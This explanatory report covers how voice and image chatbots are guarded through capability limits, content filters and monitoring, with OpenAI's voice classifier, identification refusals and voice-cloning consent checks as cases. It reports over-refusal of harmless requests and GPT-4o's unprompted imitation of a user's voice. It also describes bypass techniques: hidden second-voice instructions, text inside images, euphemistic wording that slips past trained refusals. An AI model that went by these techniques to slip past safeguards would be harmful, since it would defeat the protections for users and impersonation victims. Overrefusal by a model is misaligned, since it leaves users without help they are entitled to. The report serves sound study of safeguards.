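# Safety guardrails for voice and image chatbots: restricting capabilities, filtering content and monitoring use

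## Three kinds of safeguard and how they are tested

Chatbots such as ChatGPT began as text programs, but many now also take in speech and photographs, and reply with a synthetic voice or a new picture. People can misuse these features in ways that text alone does not allow, such as imitating a real person's voice or faking a photograph of a neighbour.

Developers have three kinds of safeguard against misuse. Capability restriction makes an ability unavailable to some or all users, so nobody has to judge individual requests. Content filtering checks each request or result against a policy and blocks violations. Usage monitoring reviews activity across an account or a whole service to find misuse, after which the company may warn the user, ban the account or report the person. Large products tend to use all three at once, and outsiders often find it hard to tell which one stopped a given request.

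### A spoken question and an edited photograph

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT's voice mode how to drill holes in a wall. Some safeguards, called capability restrictions, apply before the person speaks. According to OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Voice*, users choose from a fixed list of voices, and the main option, Live, has no video or screen sharing. A parent can also control access to voice on a linked teenager's account.

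The sound then streams to a model that listens and speaks at the same time. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes how a separate OpenAI server works alongside the model, making partial transcripts as the audio arrives, inferring whose turn it is to speak, and dividing the stream into messages like those in a text chat. The newest message stays provisional because more speech can change its wording or even which speaker it is attributed to. This work is necessary because parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still operate on separate turns.

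OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), a developer's report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards, describes a system that filters both the user's speech and the model's during the call. If it detects something potentially unsafe, it can steer the answer, cut it off, play a spoken safety message, show support resources in text or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. If a question needs more thought, the voice model passes it to a larger model, and the answer then reflects the larger model's safety training.

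After a voice chat, the chat history includes a transcript, which OpenAI warns is not verbatim. The company keeps the audio with the transcript for 30 days. The monitoring used for text chats also applies to voice chats.

Suppose someone uploads a photo of a neighbour beside his car and asks a chatbot to add a bottle in his hand and a police officer next to him. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes how such a request is checked. There are two input checks before the image model receives anything. First, a language model compares the request with OpenAI's policy and may refuse it. Then a separate safety model examines the photo and text together for signs of a malicious edit. If neither check finds a problem, the image model draws the picture, and the safety model runs an output check on it before the user sees it. People could not do these checks by hand,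 because OpenAI's figure, reported by The Next Web, is more than 3 billion images a week, or about 5,000 a second.

The records kept after a request depend on how it was made. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a regular chat stays in the account until the user deletes it, and OpenAI may keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. For businesses that build on its models through a programming interface (API), OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. These logs may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers, which are models that sort text, sound or images into allowed and not allowed.

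Monitoring uses records like these. For biological misuse, the Images 2.5 card describes automated systems and human reviewers that check conversations offline, and OpenAI suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse. Only this kind of review could reveal that a user has edited pictures of the same neighbour forty times, each time within the rules. OpenAI has since released newer versions of both products, and its *Deployment safety* index lists cards for GPT-Live-1.1 and Images 2.6, so some details may have changed.

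*Multimodal Guardrails*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, places filters not only between the model and the user but also between the model and every other component, including its memory and outside tools. CSIRO lists the computing power needed to check sound and video in real time among the drawbacks.

### Four depths of restriction

A developer can withhold an ability at four levels. At the deepest, the model never learned the ability, or the developer removed it later. OpenAI, for example, uses classifiers to remove or reduce explicit material, including sexual content involving minors, in its training data. Users cannot draw out an absent ability with clever wording, but legitimate users lose it too, and restoring it probably requires more training. It is also hard to prove that an ability is gone, since a model may piece together from permitted material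 what the developer left out.

A company can also restrict a capability by giving users no way to use it in the product, even though the model may have it. ChatGPT's fixed voices are one example, and the lack of code execution in the GPT-Live models is another. OpenAI gives that lack as one reason why the models' own cybersecurity risk is low. A company can reverse such restrictions quickly, and OpenAI says it will reassess its safeguards before it enables more tools. The lack of code execution also applies only to the voice model, which can pass work to other models that have more tools.

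Another safeguard is trained refusal, a model's learned habit of declining requests it could carry out. The habit can be narrower than its trainer intended. In *Modal Aphasia* (2025), researchers trained image models to refuse requests for pictures of feet, a harmless stand-in for a forbidden subject. The models refused most prompts that used the ordinary word, but when the prompt said "secondary balance units" instead, only one of them ever refused. The training had tied the refusal to a word, and the models could still draw feet. A trainer who doesn't know about an odd expression like this cannot test for it.

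The shallowest restriction limits an ability to certain users, places or payment tiers. For example, voice options in ChatGPT vary with the plan, region, workspace settings and parental controls. This kind of restriction depends on how well the company knows who and where the user is, so a teenager on a parent's account has the same access as the parent.

Trained refusal only partly fits in this list, because a model that refuses has to judge each request, as a filter does, while restrictions at the other three depths are set before any request arrives. The argument for calling it a restriction is that it is part of the model's own parameters. *Foundation Models as Guardrails*, by Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues, uses the same distinction to separate alignment training, which changes the model, from guardrails, which are external systems that a developer can update or replace without any retraining.

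Users mostly cannot see that line, but researchers sometimes can. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) separated replies in which the model itself declined from cases in which the system returned an error or nothing. On tasks with text output, most of GPT-5's refusals came from the model, while most of Gemini 2.5's came from the system. On tasks with image output, every refusal by either product came from the system.

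Filters are also becoming harder to distinguish from a model's own refusals. In April 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) attributed the check before image generation to safety classifiers. By September, the company described the same step as policy checks by a language model, so a filter can now be a model that reads a policy and declines a request. The April card also describes a "thinking" mode that OpenAI trained to turn a hostile request into a safe one and draw the safe version, which is neither a refusal nor a block.

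### Why sound and pictures are hard to police

A filter for typed text checks the words, but in speech the words can be harmless and the risk can lie in who says them. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the transcript the same and changing one property of the sound. One item is the question about drilling, asked in an adult's voice and then in a child's. A good answer to the child would take account of the speaker's age and suggest asking an adult for help. GPT-4o-Audio gave ordinary instructions on every child-voice item, while Gemini 3 Pro took account of the child in 39.5% of them. Among text models given the same words and a written note that the speaker was a child, the best took account of the child in 92.5% of items.

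So the models they tested had the relevant rule. Frontier models could usually identify the cue when asked about it directly, but failed to act on it in conversation. The researchers had given the models a general reminder that voices and background sounds might matter, so behaviour without one could be worse. Models refused openly harmful words about as often in speech as in text. Most of the clips were synthetic, but the researchers also made matched human recordings for four other cues, and the average scores changed by about three points at most. Newer assistants may do better.

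A filter that reads only a transcript has less information than these models, because the child's question and the adult's are the same text. Audio can also carry two voices at once. When Wang and colleagues hid an unsafe instruction in a second voice behind a harmless one, every model they tested produced some unsafe replies. For each model, at least 46.8% of those replies involved an instruction that the model handled safely when it was given alone.

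A simpler way to get past a text filter is to write the harmful instruction inside an image. Two of the guard models in *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a set of tests for systems that generate audio and video, still read only text, even when the request includes an image or a video.

The case of the neighbour's photograph is harder because neither part is suspicious on its own. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts test sets by whether the text and the image are each safe. One category pairs safe text with a safe image that together lead to unsafe output. A filter that checks each part separately can judge both correctly and still let the request through.

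Lee and colleagues measured how much the form of a request affects a model's rate of harmful output. They wrote 781 descriptions of harmful pictures and turned them into plain text requests, edits of an innocuous image, and merges of innocuous images. GPT-5's rate was 26.4% for plain text, 29.0% for edits and 34.8% for merges. Gemini 2.5 showed a different pattern, doing worst on edits (51.6%) and about equally on merges and plain text. GPT-5's rates for written replies were far lower, between 5.5% and 12.7%, but those tests used a different set of harmful targets, so the comparison is weaker evidence that pictures are less well guarded than text.

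Nguyen and colleagues note that detectors which check each part separately can also block legitimate content, because they cannot tell a benign combination from a malicious one.

Speech is also harder to check in time. A service can hold back a finished picture until the output check is done, but in live speech the listener hears the start of a sentence before the whole sentence can be checked. *SentGuard* (2026) presents a method for checking text sentence by sentence as a model writes it, but lists audio as unsolved because unsafe content in sound may unfold without clear sentence boundaries. OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani met the same difficulty when they divided speech into turns, writing that "every segmentation policy trades freshness for certainty."

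### Counting what gets through

Four measures recur in tests of these safeguards. Take an invented service that receives 1,000 requests, of which 100 violate its policy.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates the policy | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Allowed by the policy | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of violating items that the safeguard catches (80 of 100, or 80%). Precision is the share of flagged items that violate the policy (80 of 125, or 64%). Over-refusal means blocking or declining a request that the policy allows, and its rate in the table is 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision depends heavily on how common violations are. If they were much rarer than one in ten, most of the same filter's flags would be false alarms. Results also depend on what the tester counts. For example, OpenAI calculates recall for its image filters over violating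 pictures, not requests.

Making a filter or model stricter usually raises recall, but it also tends to increase over-refusal. Sometimes this happens by accident. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that when a blank image accompanied written requests, Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, refused 92.5% of harmful requests, up from 76.9%, and 15.6% of harmless ones, up from 4.5%. A test with only harmful requests would have recorded this as an improvement. Filler text raised refusals of harmless requests even further, to 29.6%, so the image may not have been the cause for this model.

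Attack success rate is the share of attempts that yield a violating result. It resembles one minus recall, and in the table it might be 20%. But if the model complied in six of the 20 cases and produced something useless, the rate depends on the judge. A judge who counts every response except a refusal still reports 20%, while one who counts only harmful responses reports 14%. The number of tries also matters. If the 100 attempts were four tries at each of 25 goals, and one success is enough to reach a goal, the 20 successes could represent anywhere from 20% to 80% of the goals.

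An attack's measured success rate depends on which judge scores the replies. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight automatic evaluators the same 1,040 replies, which two language models had produced under one jailbreak (a request written to make a model or filter let through what it should stop). The success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator. All eight agreed on 928 of the replies, most of which were obvious failures of the attack. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that a human annotator had marked as successes.

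The evaluators gave conflicting results on which model was weaker. One found the older model more vulnerable, at 4.4% against 1.9% for the newer one, but the difference was not significant after statistical correction. Another found the newer model more vulnerable, at 7.7% against 3.5%, largely because that evaluator had flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The human labels showed little difference between the models, but they came from a single annotator, so they are a reference point rather than ground truth.

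*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two attack success rates can be compared when they estimate comparable quantities, with matching definitions of success, goals and conditions, and when the judge measures those quantities accurately. It likens careless comparisons to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Rates from different publications often fail to meet these requirements, so a claim such as "the filter stops 99% of attacks" means little unless the reader knows whose attacks were used and whose judge scored them.

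### Where the evidence comes from

Developers' own tests are the most thorough because a company can switch its safeguards on and off to see which ones work. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed product. For GPT-Live, OpenAI had red teamers, people who deliberately try to make a system fail, attack the models with all system-level protections removed.

But the developer also writes the policy and picks the prompts. OpenAI built its voice tests around cases that previous models had handled badly, and says the scores do not reflect rates in real use. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it biases comparisons in favour of the new model. For Images 2.5, OpenAI cautions that its findings apply to a fixed set of hostile prompts and to the configuration it tested, and that the automated labels may contain errors. None of these results can predict what new attacks people will try.

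Attacks by outside researchers fill some of that gap. These researchers can test the same prompts on several companies' products, and they have no stake in a product's launch. A single successful attack proves that a hole exists, but a hundred failures prove much less because the next team may be more skilled. Outsiders usually have to infer the safeguards from the product's responses, and they may be testing an API whose filters differ from those of the consumer app. Their results also go out of date quickly, because a company can change a filter without telling anyone. Attack success rates also do not measure how many people attempt attacks.

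Journalists' checks are cruder and often more targeted. A reporter with an ordinary account can test a restriction in the public app soon after a company announces it. Getting past the restriction is good evidence against a claim that something is now impossible, but poor evidence of how often the restriction fails, since the reporter may make a dozen attempts and publish the ones that worked. A developer's reported failure rate of 1% and a reporter's success on the third try can therefore both be correct.

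Of the four sources, only records of real misuse, such as account bans, court cases and victims' complaints, show harm to actual people, but they include only what somebody noticed. The company's own logs come closest to showing the true rate of misuse. Writing about GPT-5.1, OpenAI distinguishes live measurements, which can track how common a risk is and how users' behaviour changes, from offline tests, which are closer to the worst case. But a live measurement depends on what share of cases the detection method catches, and outsiders rarely know that share.

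The logs also have gaps. OpenAI lets approved API customers keep their content out of its abuse-monitoring logs if they take responsibility for their own users. It still scans every image these customers upload for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for manual review.

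## ChatGPT's fixed voices and its refusal to identify people

When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, the model could speak in a voice it had just heard, and it sometimes answered when a user asked who was talking in a recording. OpenAI withheld both abilities from ChatGPT's users. It fixed the assistant's voice in advance and used a separate program to check it. It also trained the model to refuse to identify speakers, as it had done a year earlier with photographs of faces.

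### How GPT-4o keeps to one voice

Many earlier voice assistants used one program to turn speech into text, another to write a reply and a third to read the reply aloud. Only text passed between them, so the program that spoke never received the sound of the user's voice. GPT-4o does all of this in a single neural network, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024). The network that produces the spoken answer therefore also receives the user's voice, and a short clip can be enough for it to imitate that voice.

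The obvious danger is impersonation, such as uploading a clip of a relative or a politician and asking for a speech in that person's voice. During testing, OpenAI also saw rare cases in which GPT-4o began to imitate the person it was talking to without being asked. In the example OpenAI published, the model bursts out with "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice much like the red teamer's.

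OpenAI linked some of these slips to very short, often inaudible messages from the user, such as a cough or background noise on a hands-free call in a car. It did not explain the mechanism. GPT-4o generates its output piece by piece from whatever came before, so one plausible explanation is that after an almost empty turn it may continue the user's half of the conversation as well as its own. Text models sometimes do the same and write the user's next question.

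The safeguard works in three steps:

1. OpenAI puts a sample of an approved voice, made with a voice actor, in the system message, which is the material a company places ahead of the user's first words.
2. In training, OpenAI gave the model examples of ideal replies spoken in the voice from the system message, so that it learned to take its voice from there.
3. During a call, a separate classifier compares the model's speech with the chosen voice while the model is still producing it. If the two do not match, the classifier blocks the output and the conversation ends.

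The "No!" recording shows why OpenAI wanted the third step. Training makes the model unlikely to use an unapproved voice, but the model is still able to, and an odd input can trigger it. The classifier enforces the fixed list of voices by checking the output. This check is unusually simple because it doesn't require judging the user's intent or whether the words are harmful.

### What the classifier's scores mean

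In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier had a recall of 1.0 in English and in other languages, and a precision of 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. The test clips included a range of human voices, speech in OpenAI's other approved voices, and outputs in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt. Since the other approved voices also counted as violations, the classifier must be checking for the one voice the user chose, not for any approved voice.

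The perfect recall score is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not define how large a "meaningful" deviation is or publish the number of clips. If the test had contained 300 deviations and the classifier had caught them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%. The scores also describe whole conversations. Because the classifier works on a live stream, a user might hear a word or two in the wrong voice before the call ends, though that would be of little use for fraud.

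Precision is harder to interpret. On OpenAI's test material, the classifier's precision in English was 0.96, meaning that about one in 25 of the conversations it flagged was fine. In real calls the share of mistakes is probably much higher, because the voice rarely deviates. If half of the test conversations contained a deviation, a precision of 0.96 would mean false alarms in about 4% of normal conversations. On a service where one conversation in 1,000 contains a deviation, roughly 42 of every 43 cut-offs would then be mistakes. OpenAI did not publish the mix of test conversations, so the real figure could be far better, but the company acknowledges in a footnote that it disconnects more conversations than necessary.

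OpenAI describes this as a problem mainly for conversations in languages other than English. The 0.95 is an average over roughly the 20 most widely spoken languages, and some score lower than others. Red teamers helped uncover those differences, and OpenAI reused their recordings to test the classifier. A false alarm ends the user's call, which is annoying but easy to fix, so it makes sense for OpenAI to accept quite a few in exchange for high recall.

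By July 2026 OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o's voice mode with GPT-Live, and its system card for the new models has much less on the subject. Red teaming without system-level protections began before the models had received any safety training, and it included impersonation. OpenAI describes voice cloning and impersonation as areas that were "policy-compliant by default" and says it concentrated instead on problems such as sexual content and self-harm.

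This is encouraging, because it suggests that the newer models kept to their own voices even without a classifier to catch lapses. But OpenAI doesn't explain the improvement or report rates or the number of attempts, whereas the 2024 card has figures that readers can question. Perhaps the ordinary training that teaches a model its voice has become good enough, in which case a new kind of input might still make the model use another voice. Or perhaps GPT-Live is worse at copying a voice from a conversation, which would be closer to a missing ability.

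### Custom voices and proof of consent

OpenAI still offers some voice copying. As of October 2026, its developer documentation described two ways for businesses to get a custom voice for GPT-Live.

One way to create a voice starts from a recording and is open only to eligible customers, who must go through the sales team. The customer submits two clips. In the first, the speaker reads a fixed sentence, available in 16 languages, declaring that the voice is theirs and that OpenAI may make a synthetic version. The request fails if the speaker departs from the script at all. The second is a sample of up to 60 seconds, which the model copies, including the pauses and speaking habits. OpenAI rejects the request if the clips come from different speakers, and it allows each organisation at most 20 such voices. Customers cannot create voices under Zero Data Retention, the arrangement for businesses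 that do not want OpenAI to store their content.

The speaker match resembles the check on GPT-4o's voice, except that the customer supplies the reference. OpenAI knows what ChatGPT's approved voice sounds like because it made the voice, but with a custom voice it knows only that both clips contain the same voice. A convincing fake of the consent sentence might therefore pass the check, and much of the protection probably comes from the sales team's choice of customers.

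Microsoft also asks for a spoken statement before it builds a custom voice. In its version, the speaker gives their full name and names the company that will use the voice, which would make the recording hard to reuse for another company.

xAI, the company behind Grok, clones a voice from a clip of up to 120 seconds. It keeps each cloned voice within the customer's team and lets only enterprise customers create voices through the API. It has also restricted the feature by place. A copy of its instructions published by Tech Dev Notes (2026) in June limits custom voices to the United States, with the exception of Illinois. Illinois has a strict law on biometric data, which is the likely reason.

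OpenAI's other route requires no recording or consent. Any API customer can describe a voice by traits such as accent, pitch, raspiness and apparent age, and the system generates one to match. An organisation can save up to 100 of these voices. OpenAI forbids children's voices and requests to imitate a named person, a public figure or a fictional character. It also tells customers to inform listeners that the speech is AI-generated.

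Companies whose main product is voice cloning have often asked for much less. For Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, the American consumer organisation examined six of them. According to IT Brew (2025), the testers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio, as a scammer would with a clip from social media. The six services had three kinds of check:

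| Service | What it asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | A ticked box or similar declaration of the right to use the voice | Nothing to get past |
| Resemble AI | A recording made in real time | Testers got round it by playing existing audio from a computer |
| Descript | A spoken consent statement | Somewhat effective |

NBC Miami, which reported the details of the last two checks, notes that Descript's statement is hard to fake except with a clone made by another service. A service with no real check can therefore weaken the checks of a stricter service. OpenAI's consent sentence could have the same weakness, although the speaker match and the limit on who can apply would still make fraud harder.

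The test used one employee's voice on six products in early 2025, and some of the companies may have changed their rules since then. It was too small to show much about how often Resemble's or Descript's checks fail. Its size hardly matters for the other four products, because ticking a box does not prove anything about the speaker. Consumer Reports concluded that these four companies had failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. It called for a technical way to confirm consent and argued that products with minimal safeguards may already break consumer protection law.

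ChatGPT's fixed voices stop people from using it to impersonate someone, but in 2025 a fraudster could still clone a voice on one of the other services by ticking a box. The restriction probably does more to spare users from hearing their own voice answer them than to reduce fraud overall.

### Refusing to name a speaker

OpenAI could not protect people's identities in the same way, since there is no single correct answer to compare a reply with, so it trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to identify someone by their voice. The model may still name the source of a famous quotation. For example, it should name Abraham Lincoln if a stranger in a recording says "four score and seven years ago", but decline to identify a celebrity who says something ordinary.

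OpenAI compared an early version of the model with the one it released. It also tested the model on questions about a speaker's personal traits. The model should refuse to guess traits that can't be heard in a voice, such as intelligence, and answer cautiously about traits such as accent.

| Share of requests handled correctly | Early GPT-4o | Released GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a speaker by voice | 83% | 98% |
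| Answers when identification is allowed | 70% | 83% |
| Refuses or hedges correctly on personal traits | 60% | 84% |

Both identification scores improved, so the stricter model did not refuse more of the permitted requests. The training seems to have taught the model something about the difference between recognising words and recognising a voice, but the released model still refused about one in six requests it should have answered and failed to refuse about one in 50 it should have declined. OpenAI also had anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes and interruptions made the model's safety behaviour less reliable in general.

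Researchers at National Taiwan University encountered the refusals while measuring GPT-4o's audio abilities. In *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested an October 2024 version of the model on 180 speech, music and sound tasks. Two of the tasks were essentially the same, requiring the model to decide whether two clips came from the same speaker, but GPT-4o tended to refuse one and answer the other.

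The researchers suspect that the wording of the instructions caused the difference, though they also mention the quality of the recordings. They did not test different wordings on the same clips, so the cause is uncertain. The result is more telling because they were not trying to get around the safeguard; an ordinary change of dataset was enough to produce it. The test used the API, so ChatGPT itself may have behaved differently.

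GPT-4o also refused many harmless requests. Lin and colleagues found that it refused to count the speakers in a recording and declined some questions about musical genre and chords. They think the model may have refused some tasks because they were too hard, not because of a safety rule. It also refused almost every request to judge whether audio was fake, which someone might want to know about a suspicious voicemail. Users probably lost little, since the other models in the comparison did worse than random guessing on those tasks.

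OpenAI's red teamers tested speaker identification again for GPT-Live in 2026, but the card has no separate result for it.

### Faces, and the users who wanted them described

GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, refuses to say who is in a photograph or whether two photographs show the same person, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023). It also refuses most questions about traits such as age and race, and questions that a picture cannot answer, such as what job a woman does.

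OpenAI tested the refusals on public collections of photographs of celebrities and members of Congress, and used its own employees to represent less famous people. The model refused more than 98% of the time, and its rate of correct identifications was 0%. The accuracy tests offered five possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 20%, and a score of zero suggests that the model was refusing to answer rather than failing to recognize people. OpenAI's discussion of the result doesn't include a refusal rate from before the training, so the size of the training's effect is unclear.

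The Decoder reported that GPT-4 could recognise prominent people such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, because its training data contained many pictures of them. It could not recognise people with few pictures online, and it was far less capable than dedicated face search services such as Clearview AI and PimEyes. So most private individuals had some protection even without the model's refusals. The ban on comparing two photographs matters more for them, because a stalker who has a named picture of someone could otherwise use the model to look for the same face in other pictures.

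A refusal rate of 98% also doesn't show what happens in the remaining cases. In one user's account, published in the newsletter AIPressRoom, ChatGPT gave a series of wrong names for one person and apologised when the user pointed this out. Later in the same conversation, it declined to identify Jared Kushner. One anecdote is weak evidence, but it fits OpenAI's figures, in which the model sometimes failed to refuse but never gave the right name. A wrong name can also do harm, particularly if it belongs to a real person.

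Blind people objected most strongly. Be My Eyes, an app that helps blind and partially sighted people, had been testing descriptions by GPT-4V since March 2023. By September its test group had grown to 16,000 people, who requested about 25,000 descriptions a day. Many wanted to know what they or the people around them looked like, but OpenAI's system sometimes blurred faces or left them out of the description.

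Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) called the lack of face descriptions "frustrating and disappointing" for the company's users and agreed with their complaint. It argued that without them, blind people struggle to check their own appearance or enjoy family photos and social media. The company distinguished describing a face from identifying a person, which it said raised complicated legal issues that would take longer to resolve. A sighted person can see that a stranger has grey hair and is smiling without learning the stranger's name.

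OpenAI largely accepted the argument. It replied that describing faces carried risks, including privacy problems and bias, but that it was designing a way for Be My Eyes to describe people without naming them. It also hoped to someday find a way for blind people to identify others as sighted people do. It admitted that its refusals about people were "fairly broad but imperfect".

Blind people have since been able to use the app as a kind of mirror. Milagros Costabel, a blind journalist who has written about doing so, raises a different concern, which is how it affects people when a model that has learned conventional beauty standards judges their looks.

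Others thought that the ban on names went too far. In *Person identification evaluations*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user found it odd that the model would not name even famous people who had died. Another replied that somebody would then have to decide who counts as prominent, and that refusing for everyone was simplest and most effective. OpenAI listed the same problem among its open questions, with the mathematician Alan Turing as the example. A total ban is easier to teach and test than one with exceptions. GPT-4o, for example, wrongly refused one in six requests covered by its exception for famous quotations.

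### Face recognition in Meta's glasses

Smart glasses make the issue more pressing because the wearer can point a camera at strangers all day without taking out a phone. In June 2026 WIRED examined the app for Meta's glasses and found code for an unreleased feature, known internally as NameTag, that appeared designed to identify people in view of the camera. According to *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026), the feature did not seem to be switched on, although Meta had added core parts of it as early as January. Meta said it was only exploring the technology.

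Meta removed the code one day after WIRED's report (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*). By then the software was on 50 million phones. In *Meta Strips Facial Recognition Code From Smart Glasses App After Public Outcry*, Quintin and Alajaji (2026) claimed the removal as a victory for their digital rights group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and for others who had protested.

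Meta had built NameTag but not yet offered it, so the restriction was a switch that the company controlled. Meta could lift it with an app update, and has not ruled out releasing the feature. Outsiders learned how far the work had gone only because Meta had put the code on people's phones, where anyone with the right skills could inspect it. WIRED could not have found the software if Meta had kept it on its own servers.

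The glasses' physical safeguards also have limits. Horne mentions that some people disable the light that shows the camera is recording so they can film in secret.

### Why the voice restriction held better

On the published evidence, OpenAI's control over GPT-4o's voice worked better than its refusals to identify people. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful change of voice, whereas the released model failed to refuse about 2% of requests to identify a speaker. Outside researchers then found that the model refused one version of a task but answered another. The comparison is not quite fair, because the perfect score comes from OpenAI's own tests and the inconsistency from an outside one. The two safeguards were also tested on different material. Still, there is good reason to expect the difference to be real.

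The classifier checks in every call whether GPT-4o's speech matches the chosen voice. The user's wording does not affect this check, because the classifier is a separate program that takes no instructions from the user. Someone might persuade GPT-4o to attempt an impression, but the impression would still have to pass the classifier.

Whether the model may name a person depends on how it identified them. It may answer "That is Abraham Lincoln" if it recognised the words of a speech, but not if it recognised the voice. Similarly, the name of someone in a photograph could come from a caption, a badge or the person's face. A filter that checked only the reply could not tell which source the model had used, and one that blocked every name would also block acceptable answers to ordinary questions. The model therefore has to interpret the request and the evidence together, and a change in the request's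 wording can cause it to make mistakes.

OpenAI's fixed safeguard for faces was to blur them, which kept the model from recognising a face however the user phrased the question. But blurring also removed the descriptions that blind users needed, and OpenAI began looking for a more selective safeguard. The trade-off was much easier with voices. The restriction could be strict partly because most people who talk to ChatGPT do not need it to sound like a particular person.

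That advantage shrinks as OpenAI offers more voices. A custom voice made from a recording still has a reference, but the customer provides it. A voice made from a written description has no reference, and OpenAI mentions no step that compares the result with real people's voices. Its rule against imitation covers requests that name someone, so a customer who describes a well-known actor's voice closely enough without naming the actor may get something similar. It is unclear how similar the voice would be, and OpenAI warns only that its generated voices may not be unique.

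## Safety checks on live speech in ChatGPT

A program can compare ChatGPT's voice with a sample of the approved one, but there is no such reference for what the voice ought to say, so OpenAI has to judge the words themselves. Since July 2026, it has had to do this in conversations without clear turns, because GPT-Live, the family of voice models it released that month, can listen and talk at the same time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as voice chat and dictation.

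### From turns to continuous speech

OpenAI's first voice mode, like other early assistants, passed text between separate programs. It was slow and stilted, but a filter made for typed chats could check both sides of the conversation.

Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, used a single model to process and generate speech, but it still waited for a silence before answering. It sometimes mistook a short pause or background noise for the end of the user's turn and interrupted them. However, waiting for a silence gave a filter a natural point at which to check what the user had said.

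GPT-Live has no such moment. It processes incoming sound continuously and decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It can also say "mhmm" while the user is still talking. At launch, paying users got the larger GPT-Live-1 by default and free users got GPT-Live-1 mini.

### Steering, interrupting and hanging up

OpenAI runs a filter on both sides of a call. When the filter finds a problem, the system can steer the model towards a safer answer, which the user may not notice, or give a spoken safety message. It ends the call only in higher-risk cases.

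The milder responses matter most when someone talks about suicide, because hanging up on a person in distress could make things worse. OpenAI adapted ChatGPT's existing self-harm support for voice, including an offer of help from a crisis line. It also trained the model to behave in an age-appropriate way with teenagers, and OpenAI may notify a linked parent if there are signs of possible self-harm or suicidal intent.

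Conversations about biological and chemical dangers get a harsher response. Automated monitors may interrupt and end the call, or make the service worse for someone who keeps trying, though OpenAI doesn't explain how. Its safety advisers concluded that neither GPT-Live model could plausibly reach the company's "High" risk level in this area on its own. But the larger model that GPT-Live consults, originally GPT-5.5, contains much more knowledge of the subject, so the monitors on the call supplement that model's own safeguards.

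The July system card gives no recall or precision figures for any of these live checks. OpenAI published such figures in 2024 for the classifier that kept GPT-4o to its approved voice, so readers know less about the newer and more difficult safeguard.

### Delay and the words that get out

OpenAI has not said how long its checks take to reach a decision. English speakers say about 150 words a minute, so if a check took two seconds, the listener would hear about five words before the system could react. OpenAI could prevent this by holding back all speech for two seconds, but that would delay every reply by the same amount. Uberti and Malkani, the OpenAI engineers who described the system, wanted the sub-second responses that people expect in conversation.

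Interrupting speech after five words works better against some harms than others. The first five words of instructions for making a weapon are nearly useless, so even a late interruption prevents most of the damage. But a slur, a sexual remark to a child or a sentence that encourages suicide can do its harm within those five words. Interruption is a poor safeguard against these, so preventing them depends mainly on the model's training.

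GPT-Live's design prioritizes speed. Sound travels between the user and the model on a dedicated path, while slower work, such as using tools or saving the conversation, happens separately so it cannot delay the audio. Uberti and Malkani do not say exactly where each safety check runs, but the safety systems that rely on the server's reconstructed messages can probably stop a sentence partway through but not check it before the user starts hearing it.

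The server also has to decide when a message is finished. Suppose a user says "How do I kill", pauses, and adds "the weeds in my drive?" If a safety check acts on the first half, it might interrupt a harmless question. Waiting for the rest will reduce mistakes, but the model may already be answering by the time the check runs.

OpenAI's engineers dealt with a similar problem by keeping two records of each conversation. The app displays a provisional record because it can correct the text if the transcript changes, while the analytics system waits for the final record. Neither is ideal for a safety check during a call. The final record comes late, and a check that uses the provisional one might interrupt the speaker by mistake, which is harder to undo than an error in displayed text.

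Overlapping speech also makes safety checks harder, because the server may at first attribute words to the wrong speaker. The system has to stop an unsafe sentence from the model, but the model may still be able to give a good answer to one from the user.

Uberti and Malkani explain that an "mm hmm" the assistant speaks over the user should not necessarily become a separate message. This makes the chat history easier to read. But if a user is describing a delusion or a plan to hurt someone, a "yeah" from the assistant could sound like agreement, and a safety system that reads only the messages might miss it. OpenAI does not discuss this case, though its checks on the audio itself may cover it.

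### What a transcript leaves out

Even a complete transcript omits tone and pacing. "I'm fine" looks the same written down whether someone says it cheerfully or through tears. The speaker's age can also change what a good answer is, as the test with a child's question about drilling showed.

The model's delivery can also be a problem. A sentence that looks harmless in writing may be sexual when the model whispers it, and a check on the text would let it through. OpenAI already listed erotic and violent speech among GPT-4o's risks in 2024.

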